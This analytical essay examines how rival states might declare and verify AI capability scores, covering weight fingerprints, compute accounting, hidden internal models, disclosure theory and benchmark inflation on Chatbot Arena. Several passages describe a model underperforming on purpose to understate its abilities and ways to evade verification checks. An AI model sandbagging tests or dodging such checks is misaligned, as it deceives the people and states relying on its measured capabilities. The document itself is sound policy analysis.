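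Suppose a state declares a score of 62% along with the fingerprint of the model that earned it, a code calculated from the model's weights. When visitors come to check, a computer that both sides have inspected calculates the fingerprint of the weights presented for testing. If the fingerprints match, the visitors are testing the declared model. They could later ask for the same calculation on the chips that run the model for its users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using confidential computing to confirm that the tested model is also the one users get, though existing chips may not be secure enough for this.

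A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same, and the state could still run them with better scaffolding the next day. Fine-tuning produces a new file with an unrelated fingerprint, and inspectors can't tell from the two fingerprints whether the new version is slightly more polite or much better at hacking. Developers can also store the results of fine-tuning in a small add-on file and leave the original weights untouched, so inspectors who check only the main file would still find a match.

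A model whose fingerprint doesn't match the declared one isn't proof of cheating, because developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Rounding changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect the model's ability. The states would have to register each version and agree on a quick retest for any that inspectors don't recognise.

### Internal models in late 2026

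In *Scoop*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and the spokespeople quoted didn't confirm the size of the gap. Some public evidence supports it, though. Mills notes that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

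The gap isn't always so large. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its best released model. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic also told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, so a declaration of every model would consist mostly of discarded experiments. The developer may not know which version is strongest, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

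Companies sometimes publish information about internal models anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses Model 2 alongside Mythos 5, and the loss figures that OpenAI released in November include one for an internal model. But these companies chose what to disclose. Two states would need a rule about when a model has to be declared, because a company can have a model for months before releasing it.

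Anthropic's recent decisions suggest several possible moments for declaring a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had restricted its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring (reported in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones. An agreement could require the declaration during such a wait.

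An undeclared model matters even if it is only a few months ahead of the declared one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the declared models are six months apart, an undeclared Chinese model six months ahead of the declared one would erase the American lead, while an equivalent American model would double it.

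Military and classified systems may never appear in a company's records. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American agencies that work with classified material. If an agency fine-tunes a model for hacking on its own network, the developer may not know how capable the model has become. A government could therefore declare every model its companies have and still omit the one that most worries its rival.

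### Ways to look for an undeclared model

Baker and colleagues divide the search into two tasks. Verifiers have to account for what the chips in known data centres are doing and make sure there are no hidden data centres. Both tasks focus on chips because training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months.

In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a log of what its chips did. Verifiers check parts of the log, for example by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both states trust. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a secret training run.

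It is difficult to show that the declared models are a state's strongest. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If verifiers confirm how 40 million of them were used, 3.2 million, or about 7%, remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using less than that, about 2.8 million, to train V3, a leading Chinese model when it was released in December 2024. Accounting for chip-hours could therefore catch a very large secret training run but might miss a small, efficient one.

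Records of training runs make it harder to disguise one project as another. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. This could expose a company that had logged work on a secret model as work on a harmless one. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code and data to pass such partial checks, and researchers still need tests that detect this.

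States could also monitor the chips directly, by intercepting the data that passes between them or measuring their power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from other work when the operator is trying to hide it. They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but a slow connection to the outside could still be used to answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The restriction would probably do less to prevent reinforcement learning, because much of that work is generating attempts at tasks, which the slow connection allows.

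Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding a secret data centre is harder, partly because a developer could spread training across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them. New chips could also help prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This could reveal that someone had moved chips to a secret site, but it would miss chips that a state had smuggled or made before the tracking began.

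All these checks have trouble detecting models obtained through distillation or theft. Distillation usually needs far less computation than training the original model, and copying stolen weights needs almost none. A state that stole its rival's best model might suddenly have a stronger model than any it had declared, with no training run for inspectors to find. The victim could recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, but the thief could change the fingerprint with a few minutes of fine-tuning.

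People who know about a hidden model could report it, whatever its size and even if it was stolen. If each person independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 87% when 200 people know and about 10% when ten do. Interviews could also catch staff in contradictions, though the most secret projects would presumably involve a few people chosen for their loyalty. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would weaken this check.

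The outside evaluators that Anthropic has let in would probably hear about a model that staff use heavily. Anthropic also wants such evaluators to monitor how it divides its computing power. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord on AI recommended similar steps for the whole industry. These evaluators would still not see a military project elsewhere.

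Intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding military models, because they can look without the other state's permission. They might find a stolen model through an informant or an intercepted message, but they could miss even a large one if its developers kept quiet. A state that discovers a hidden model may also be unable to prove that the model exists without exposing its source.

Baker and colleagues think these approaches would work better together. An exchange that began soon would have to rely mainly on whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, because the first two need the least preparation and the technical approaches aren't ready.

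### Predicting a score from training computation

If a state declares its training computation as well as its scores, its rival can check whether the two are consistent. Suppose country A's last model took 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 150 on a capability index, and past experience suggests that ten times the computation adds 10 points. A year later, country A declares a new model that took 10²⁷ operations.

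Computation alone would put the new model at 160, but developers also learn to get more out of each operation. If efficiency tripled during the year, the new training run was worth 30 times the old one, and the predicted score is 150 + 10 × log₁₀ 30, or about 165. The prediction depends heavily on the size of this gain:

| Efficiency gain over the year | Value of the new run compared with the old one | Predicted score |
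| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 times | 160 |
| 2 times | 20 times | 163 |
| 3 times | 30 times | 165 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 170 |

If country B considers any gain from twofold to tenfold plausible, it should expect a score between 163 and 170. It also has to allow for errors in the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Country B might therefore add 3 points at each end and expect a score between 160 and 173.

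Now suppose that country A declares a score of 155. If efficiency tripled, a model with that score should have needed only about a tenth of the declared computation. Country A might have used the other nine tenths for a second, undeclared model, which would score about 164.

A shortfall can also have innocent explanations. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the training run may have gone badly. The developer may have done little reinforcement learning, which is probably why GPT-4.5 scored below o3 despite its better pretraining. Country B should therefore ask for the training records and a retest before accusing anyone.

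A state that declares a score within the predicted range could still be hiding a stronger model. If country A has a model that scores 170 but declares one that scores 163, country B has no reason to be suspicious. The range also widens if country B has no newer model for comparison. Over two years, yearly gains of twofold to tenfold multiply to between 4 and 100 times. For the same tenfold increase in computation, the predictions then run from 166 to 180, a range twice as wide even before country B allows for errors in the index.

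Past trends don't narrow the range much, because they can change suddenly. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. A rival that extended the old trend in February would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, while the new trend implies a fall of about 0.12.

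Even a perfect prediction of loss would leave a lot of uncertainty about the score, because it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. The size of those gains is also uncertain. Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress among open models comes at equal loss, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. States should therefore declare the computation they use for reinforcement learning separately.

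The prediction also depends on the state reporting its computation honestly. A state that hides a model will probably hide the computation used to train it too, so the check is useful only if compute accounting works reasonably well.

### Declaring every model above a threshold

A government can't be certain that nobody in the country has a stronger model, so a promise to declare the strongest one is easy to break by accident. States could instead promise to declare every model above a stated level of computation or use, such as 10²⁶ operations of training or an average of 5,000 chips running the model. They would then have less freedom to choose what to declare than New START gave its parties over missile launches. Compute accounting is also better suited to checking this promise, since it works best on large projects.

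A computation threshold would miss distilled and stolen models, and perhaps a strong model that a skilled team had trained with little computation. The threshold would also have to fall over time. If training efficiency triples every year, after two years developers need only a ninth of the computation to train an equally strong model.

A usage threshold would catch a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use heavily. But it might miss a model that only a few people are allowed to use, whether the developer restricts access out of caution or to keep the model secret. Some dangerous uses also need very little computation. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Britain's hardest test network typically cost $168 each, so an intelligence agency could attempt a hundred such attacks for about $17,000 without coming near a threshold of 5,000 chips.

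The states could add a rule that each must declare, within 30 days, any model that beats its declared one on the agreed tests, however small the model is and however few people use it. Inspectors couldn't check this by counting chips, and a state could avoid the rule by not running the tests. But a whistleblower who saw a higher score would know that the state had to declare the model, and a state caught hiding one couldn't claim that it was too small to count.

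## Incentives to overstate or understate

A state that hides its best model wants to look weaker than it is. States also have reasons to look stronger than they are, and one government may have reasons of both kinds, because several audiences react to its scores:

| Audience | Reason to look strong | Reason to look weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival's military | Deter an attack | Hide a lead, and avoid provoking a race |
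| The rival's negotiators | Get better terms | Avoid demands for limits |
| The rival's export-control officials | Suggest that the controls have failed | Avoid tighter controls |
| Allies | Persuade them to adopt the state's technology | Avoid requests to share it |
| Investors and customers | Attract money | Hardly any |
| The developer's own government | Win contracts | Avoid restrictions |

It isn't always obvious whether a state will tend to overstate or understate its results. For example, American officials might conclude from high Chinese scores that their chip controls don't work, or that they should tighten them.

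A state also can't easily give each audience a different score. When a company advertises a new model to customers, the rival's intelligence service sees the advertising too, so the company's government would struggle to declare a low score for that model. Understatement is a bigger worry for internal models and for abilities that companies don't advertise.

### Why rivals can't just tell each other the truth

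Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would be better off with a deal. In one example, two states have to divide $100. They can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

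The two states could correct such a mistake by sharing what they know about their forces, but each also wants favorable terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter challenges or win concessions, or conceal it because revealing it would make the state more vulnerable. In Fearon's model, an announcement that a state can make without penalty therefore carries no information. If the other side demanded less whenever a state claimed to be strong, weak states would make the same claim, and the other side would learn to ignore it. A signal is informative only if a weaker state couldn't send it or wouldn't want to.

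Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it didn't think Japan would dare to fight. Japan knew much more than Russia did about the untested Japanese army, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it boasted, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

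A test score could avoid part of Japan's problem. A state that proved its hacking ability by describing a real attack would help its rival fix the flaw the attack exploits, but a high score on agreed tasks can show the ability without revealing a plan. If the testing was honest, a weaker state also couldn't produce that score.

Even if believable scores let two states agree about who is stronger today, the declining one may still attack early, because its rising rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. This is Fearon's other main explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem adds even more to the risk of war over advanced AI than private information does. If so, a state about to pull far ahead has a strong reason to understate its capabilities.

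### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully exaggerated its strength for several years. In August 1957 it tested its first successful intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building such missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, attributes the mistake to Soviet secrecy, deceptive Soviet announcements, poor American intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the missile tests.

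American agencies' estimates of the number of Soviet missile launchers for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document published by the U.S. State Department, and the official estimate was 50 to 100. In September 1961, the agencies cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25. The new *National Intelligence Estimate*, also published by the State Department, notes that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great missile strength. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and still believed that the Soviets had about 50. The real number was lower than even the new estimate.

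The correction came mainly from spy planes and satellites. Bird and Bird write that the agencies found the gap actually favoured the United States, which exposed the Soviet bluff during the Berlin crisis. The new estimate of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 held up fairly well, while the Air Force's intelligence chief expected about 250. A later estimate, also published by the U.S. State Department, put the number in October 1963 at 105 to 120.

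The bluff probably hurt the Soviets more than it helped them. According to Bird and Bird, the apparent success of the missile and Sputnik led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Soviet talk of a large missile force must have added to the pressure for these programmes.

The Soviet missile had worked in tests, but the Americans overestimated how many there were. A state could mislead a rival about AI in a similar way, by declaring a genuine high score for a model that it can't afford to run on a large scale. Satellites eventually corrected the missile count, but it would be harder for them to show that a state can't run its model widely.

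### The disclosure theorem

Economists have a more hopeful result for cases where the other side can check a declaration. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who can stay silent but can't lie will end up revealing everything. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, explains the result with a company whose value lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The same steps work for test scores. Suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that each state knows its own score, and that every state wants to look strong:

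1. If a state says nothing, its rival assumes the average, which is 50.
2. Every state with a score above 50 therefore prefers to declare it.
3. The rival realises that a silent state must have a score of 50 or less, so it now reads silence as 25.
4. States between 25 and 50 declare their scores, and the rival reads silence as 12.5.
5. The same reasoning repeats until only a state with a score of zero has nothing to gain by declaring.

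Nobody has to wait for these rounds to happen, because each state can work through them in advance and declare its score straight away.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a buyer who is extremely skeptical. If a salesman truthfully reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that it barely meets it. A rival state told that a test score was "at least 62%" would likewise assume 62%, since a state that wanted to look strong would have declared a higher score if it had one.

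The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The rival can check the score.** If it can't, the declaration is only the kind of free announcement that Fearon's states ignore.
- **The rival knows that the state has a score.** Suppose instead that half of all states haven't tested their models. A state with a low score can then pretend to be one of them, and every state below about 41 will stay silent.
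- **Declaring costs nothing.** If the secrets that a state reveals by declaring are worth 10 points to it, states below 20 will stay silent. If they are worth 50 points, every state will.
- **Every state wants to look strong, and its rival knows this.**

A second set of slides, from Duke University (2025), explains that silence implies the worst possible news only if the silent party has the information and loses nothing by disclosing it. Both conditions could easily fail for AI, because governments often don't know what their companies' models can do, and a score can reveal valuable secrets.

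Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back, which would be difficult with internal AI models. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of information. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a state could report only three of its ten benchmark results and chose 90%, 80% and 70%, its rival should assume the other seven are 70% or lower.

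### Why the theorem fails for a state that wants to look weak

The argument works in reverse only if a state can prove that its model is weak as easily as it can prove that its model is strong. In that case, if every state wanted to look weak, its rival would first read silence as 50, so states below 50 would declare. The rival would then read silence as 75, then as 87.5, and so on up to 100.

A high score on secret tasks is hard to fake, but a state can easily get a low one by testing less thoroughly or having its model underperform on purpose. A state whose true level is 90 can therefore produce any score up to 90, while a state at 30 can't get above 30. When both states want to look strong, each shows its best result and so reveals its true level to the other, but the stronger state can match the weaker one's results exactly if both want to look weak.

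Suppose every state that scores above 30 declares 30. A rival that understands this will conclude that the true level is between 30 and 100, or 65 on average. A state would then do better to declare 20, until the others do the same. Eventually they all declare zero, and the rival assumes an average of 50, as it would have without an exchange.

In practice, a rival often won't know whether a state wants to overstate or understate its scores. A state that withholds them might be hiding weakness or strength. The rival then has no reason to lower its guess from 50, so the theorem's reasoning fails at the first step. High scores would still be informative. But a government that fears an unpleasant surprise cares most about whether low scores are true, and those would be the least reliable results in an exchange.

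### How developers inflate scores

High scores are hard to fake only if the tasks are secret and the state can't choose which results to show. Public rankings of AI models illustrate what happens otherwise. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

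"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that training on data from the site Chatbot Arena can greatly improve a model's results on similar questions. The researchers trained versions of one model on equal amounts of data, with different shares of it from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The improvement on other tasks was limited. A state may therefore be able to inflate its test results without stealing the exact tasks, by practising on tasks from the same source.

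LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it isn't representative of a site where people vote. This is a fair objection to a claim about Chatbot Arena, but it matters less for an exchange between states, whose tests would probably look more like ArenaHard.

The better-known finding is about selective submission. Some developers tested many versions of a model privately on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, not counting another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted pairs of their own models:

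| What they submitted | Scores | Other models ranked in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical copies of a small model | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of a larger model | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The paper also includes simulations of the benefit of testing several versions, but the results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It added that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error, and that any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also promised that if a developer tested more than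 ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial response on social media did not address the cherry-picking. LMArena is right that new votes will correct a score that was merely lucky, but they won't correct for a developer choosing the version voters happen to like over one that is more capable in general. LMArena considers it a good thing that developers can find their best version this way, which is reasonable if the ranking is meant to measure popularity with voters.

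Luck would be a bigger problem for a test between states than for a ranking based on votes, because no new votes would arrive afterwards to correct a lucky score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If its developer runs the whole test 27 times and its government declares only the best result, the declared score will typically be about 70%.

### When a high score brings restrictions

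Successful understatement leaves little evidence, since nobody publishes it. But in June 2026 the American government gave companies a reason to consider it. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered the company's foreign employees, so Anthropic had to disable the models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, by which time customers had been without access for almost three weeks.

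*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to concerns about the release of Fable 5. By that account, the company's conduct triggered the controls rather than a test result, so this isn't a clean example of a high score leading to restrictions.

Still, the government would probably have cared much less about a weak model. A company that has seen its competitor's best products disappear for weeks has some reason to test its own less thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Its government might then unknowingly declare a score that is too low.

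The same problem arises between states if one of them uses the other's declared scores to justify tighter export controls. They could promise not to use the scores that way, but the promise would be hard to enforce because officials would still know the scores.

### Remedies

Secret tasks are the best protection against training on the test, but they work less well if the state knows what kind of task to expect. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), for instance, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users keep asking new questions. Secret tasks also don't prevent a state from reporting only the best of many runs or from understating its results.

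Random retests would correct lucky scores. If the model with a declared score of 70% took the test again with 100 new tasks, it would probably score about 60%. A 10-point drop wouldn't prove that the state had cheated, but the states could agree that the retest result replaces the declared one. They wouldn't need to repeat every test. If a state declares eight scores and has inflated two of them, retesting three at random has a 64% chance of covering at least one inflated score.

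Retests are much less useful against understatement, because a state that held back the first time can do so again unless the visiting testers get deep access to its model.

Another way to discourage understatement is to penalize a state if its model later proves more capable than declared, for example if the declared score was 30% but the model can solve 80% of the tasks. A penalty deters a state only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the state gains by hiding the capability. If the chance is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain.

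Penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence. *No news is good news* similarly finds that the risk of lawsuits may make investors less skeptical. The effect may be weaker between states, since they wouldn't normally pay each other damages. It is still a good reason to make declarations compulsory instead of only punishing states that hide something.

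A penalty for understating scores could hit an honest state, because someone may find a better way to use its model after the declaration. The states could apply the penalty only when a later score exceeds the declared score by more than the declared margin. Deeper inspection of the next model would be a fitting penalty, since a state that understates its scores is trying to protect its secrets. The agreement would also have to cap the margin, or a state could declare 30% with a margin of 60 points and almost never face a penalty.

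## How quickly a declared score goes out of date

A truthful score can mislead a rival within months. The state may get a stronger model, so that the declared score no longer describes its best one, or someone may build better scaffolding that improves the declared model's performance. For example, two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A rival will usually hear about a stronger model once a company releases it. Better scaffolding is harder to notice because the model keeps its name and fingerprint.

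### How fast scores rise

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted this trend to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026. Earlier models, which didn't reason at length before answering, had improved by about 6 points a year. Newer results fit the trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a value the trend line reaches in late September. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

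Time horizons have grown even faster. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. METR's November update still shows exponential growth on some abilities, according to Newsroom America. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though one possible bias in the human timings could not be tested.

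Six months is about 182 days, or slightly more than two doublings, so the best time horizon should grow about fourfold. The same calculation for other periods gives:

| Age of the score | Rise in the best index score | Growth in the best time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 2 times |
| 6 months | 7 points | 4 times |
| 12 months | 14 points | 17 times |

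Under New START, missile data could arrive almost 18 months after a flight. An AI score that old would be about 21 points behind.

Progress inside companies may be faster than these public figures suggest. METR's trend for Anthropic's version of the index is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, though the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at the first Mythos model and then progress at the old rate. The lasting acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and a rival wouldn't normally see those.

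Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. If the pace of the public trend also doubled, a three-month-old score would be as outdated as a six-month-old score is now.

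Scores may go out of date more slowly for practical work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can easily check the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These results are a good reason not to read the table above as growth in a country's research output, though it still describes how quickly the kind of score that states would probably exchange goes out of date.

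The rates also leave out any gains from scaffolding added after a state has declared a model, because they compare new models with older ones. Nobody has published a yearly rate for these gains, and one would be hard to estimate because they come in jumps and depend heavily on the test.

Abilities also get cheaper. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, on a different index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A state's declared score could therefore still be correct even though the state could now run nearly seven times as many equally capable copies for the same money.

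### When age matters more than measurement error

OpenAI's o1 has one of the more precise scores on the index, with a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7. That range is 2.8 points wide, and the best score rises by that much in about ten weeks. The highest-scoring models have ranges about 6 points wide.

A rival mostly worries that the other state is stronger than declared, so it should look at the upper end of the score's uncertainty range. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, with an upper limit of 164.4. On the current trend, scores rise by those 3.3 points in about three months. After that, the rival has more reason to worry about what the state has built since the test than about measurement error.

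Measurement error matters for longer when the score is a time horizon. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the upper end of its 95% range was 66 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, the best horizon would take more than seven months to grow from 12 to 66 hours.

The more precise a test is, the sooner a score's age matters more than its error. When METR added tasks in January, the upper limit of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The time needed for age to outweigh error therefore fell from about six months to three and a half. States should improve the test before they report more often, since a monthly score with an error equal to half a year's progress would add little.

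### When to report

An agreement could require reports on fixed dates, at each release, or whenever the best score has risen by a set amount. Epoch AI's data show which reports each rule would have required between 1 January and 13 August 2026. In that time, American companies (counting Google DeepMind) released 35 of the models in the data and Chinese companies released 22. The costs below assume that one full round of testing costs $4 million, the maximum under the effort standard suggested earlier.

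| Rule | American reports | Chinese reports | Largest unreported gain (US / China) | Maximum cost of American reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every six months | 2 | 2 | 7.4 / 7.1 points | $8 million |
| Every three months | 3 | 3 | 3.9 / 4.2 points | $12 million |
| Every release | 35 | 22 | None | $140 million |
| Every release that beats the country's best | 4 | 6 | None | $16 million |
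| Best score 3 points above the last report | 2 | 2 | 1.2 / 2.9 points | $8 million |

These gains cover released models only, and they assume that a state can test a model on the day it comes out.

**Fixed dates.** Under the six-month rule, the declared score was most out of date on 30 June. A rival still relying on America's January report would have thought the best model scored 155, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Reporting on fixed dates takes few resources and is easy to plan for, but a company could hold back a release until the day after a report. The main advantage of fixed dates is that they can catch improvements in scaffolding. If the state has to retest its declared model every quarter with the best software it has, a gain will appear in the next report even if no new model has come out.

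Reporting every release would mostly produce scores for small, cheap models that a rival has little reason to fear. The cost is affordable, but the test setups would also take 420 expert-weeks of work, or about 13 people working full time. Limiting reports to models that beat the country's previous best would have cut the American total from 35 to four. At least two more reports would have followed by late November, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

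Testing takes time too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check for cheating. METR published its Claude Opus 4.6 result 15 days after the model's release, but its Gemini 3 Pro result took 77 days, during which the index trend rose by 3 points. In May it still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR is a small organisation that doesn't promise to cover every model. A government institute would need a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

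Requiring a new report only after **a set rise in the score** produces few reports and limits how far a rival's information can fall behind. But a state can't know whether a model has passed the trigger until it tests the model, so it would still need a quick screening test for most releases. Chance can also set off the trigger. If the errors in two scores are independent and each has a 90% range about 6 points wide, a new model that is no better than the old one will score at least 3 points higher about one time in eight.

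The size of the trigger is hard to choose because a point doesn't stand for the same improvement everywhere on such a scale, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required a report at each doubling would have produced a burst of reports between 3 and 30 minutes.

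Dangerous abilities need their own triggers, because a trigger based on a general index could also miss the change a rival cares about most. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only about 4 points apart, but Sol never got through Britain's hardest test network, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. Under a 5-point trigger, the American government would not have had to report the difference.

Requiring a new score **before internal use or a large training run** would cover the months a model may spend inside a company before its release, which the other rules miss. At the public rate, scores rise 3.5 points in three months, so a lag of that length would increase the gap on the worst day under the six-month rule to about 11 points. The lag isn't always that long. dprkay notes that two of Anthropic's unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates,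 or about three weeks of progress at the company's own rate.

Nobody outside the companies can count the reports this rule would have produced. It would have produced at least as many as the release rule, because companies use their models internally before selling them, plus some for models that were never released. A test that takes one to two weeks would fit within the two-week wait that Anthropic is trying out.

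Before a training run there is nothing to test, so the state could only declare its plans and a forecast. Epoch AI's trend predicted a score between 165 and 175 for the next record model if it came out in early December, a range much wider than the error on a tested model's score. Developers can probably forecast their own models more accurately, and METR's investigators saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Such a forecast would give a rival months of warning, but it would also be among the secrets a company least wants to share.

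The best combination is probably a quarterly report that includes a retest of the declared model, plus an extra report before a company widely uses any model that beats the declared one by 3 points. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, the United States would have made three regular reports and perhaps two or three extra ones. These would have cost at most about $24 million, plus the cost of the screening tests.

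### Replacing a test during the agreement

At these rates, the best models soon approach a test's maximum score. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch AI's formula. If its successors gain 14 capability points a year, the best score will be about 80% after one year and 94% after two. On a steeper benchmark such as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same gain will raise the best score from 50% to 95% in one year. A five-year agreement would therefore need several tests.

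METR's own tests went out of date even faster. The January 2026 version raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) called this version nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and by May its results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR added much longer tasks.

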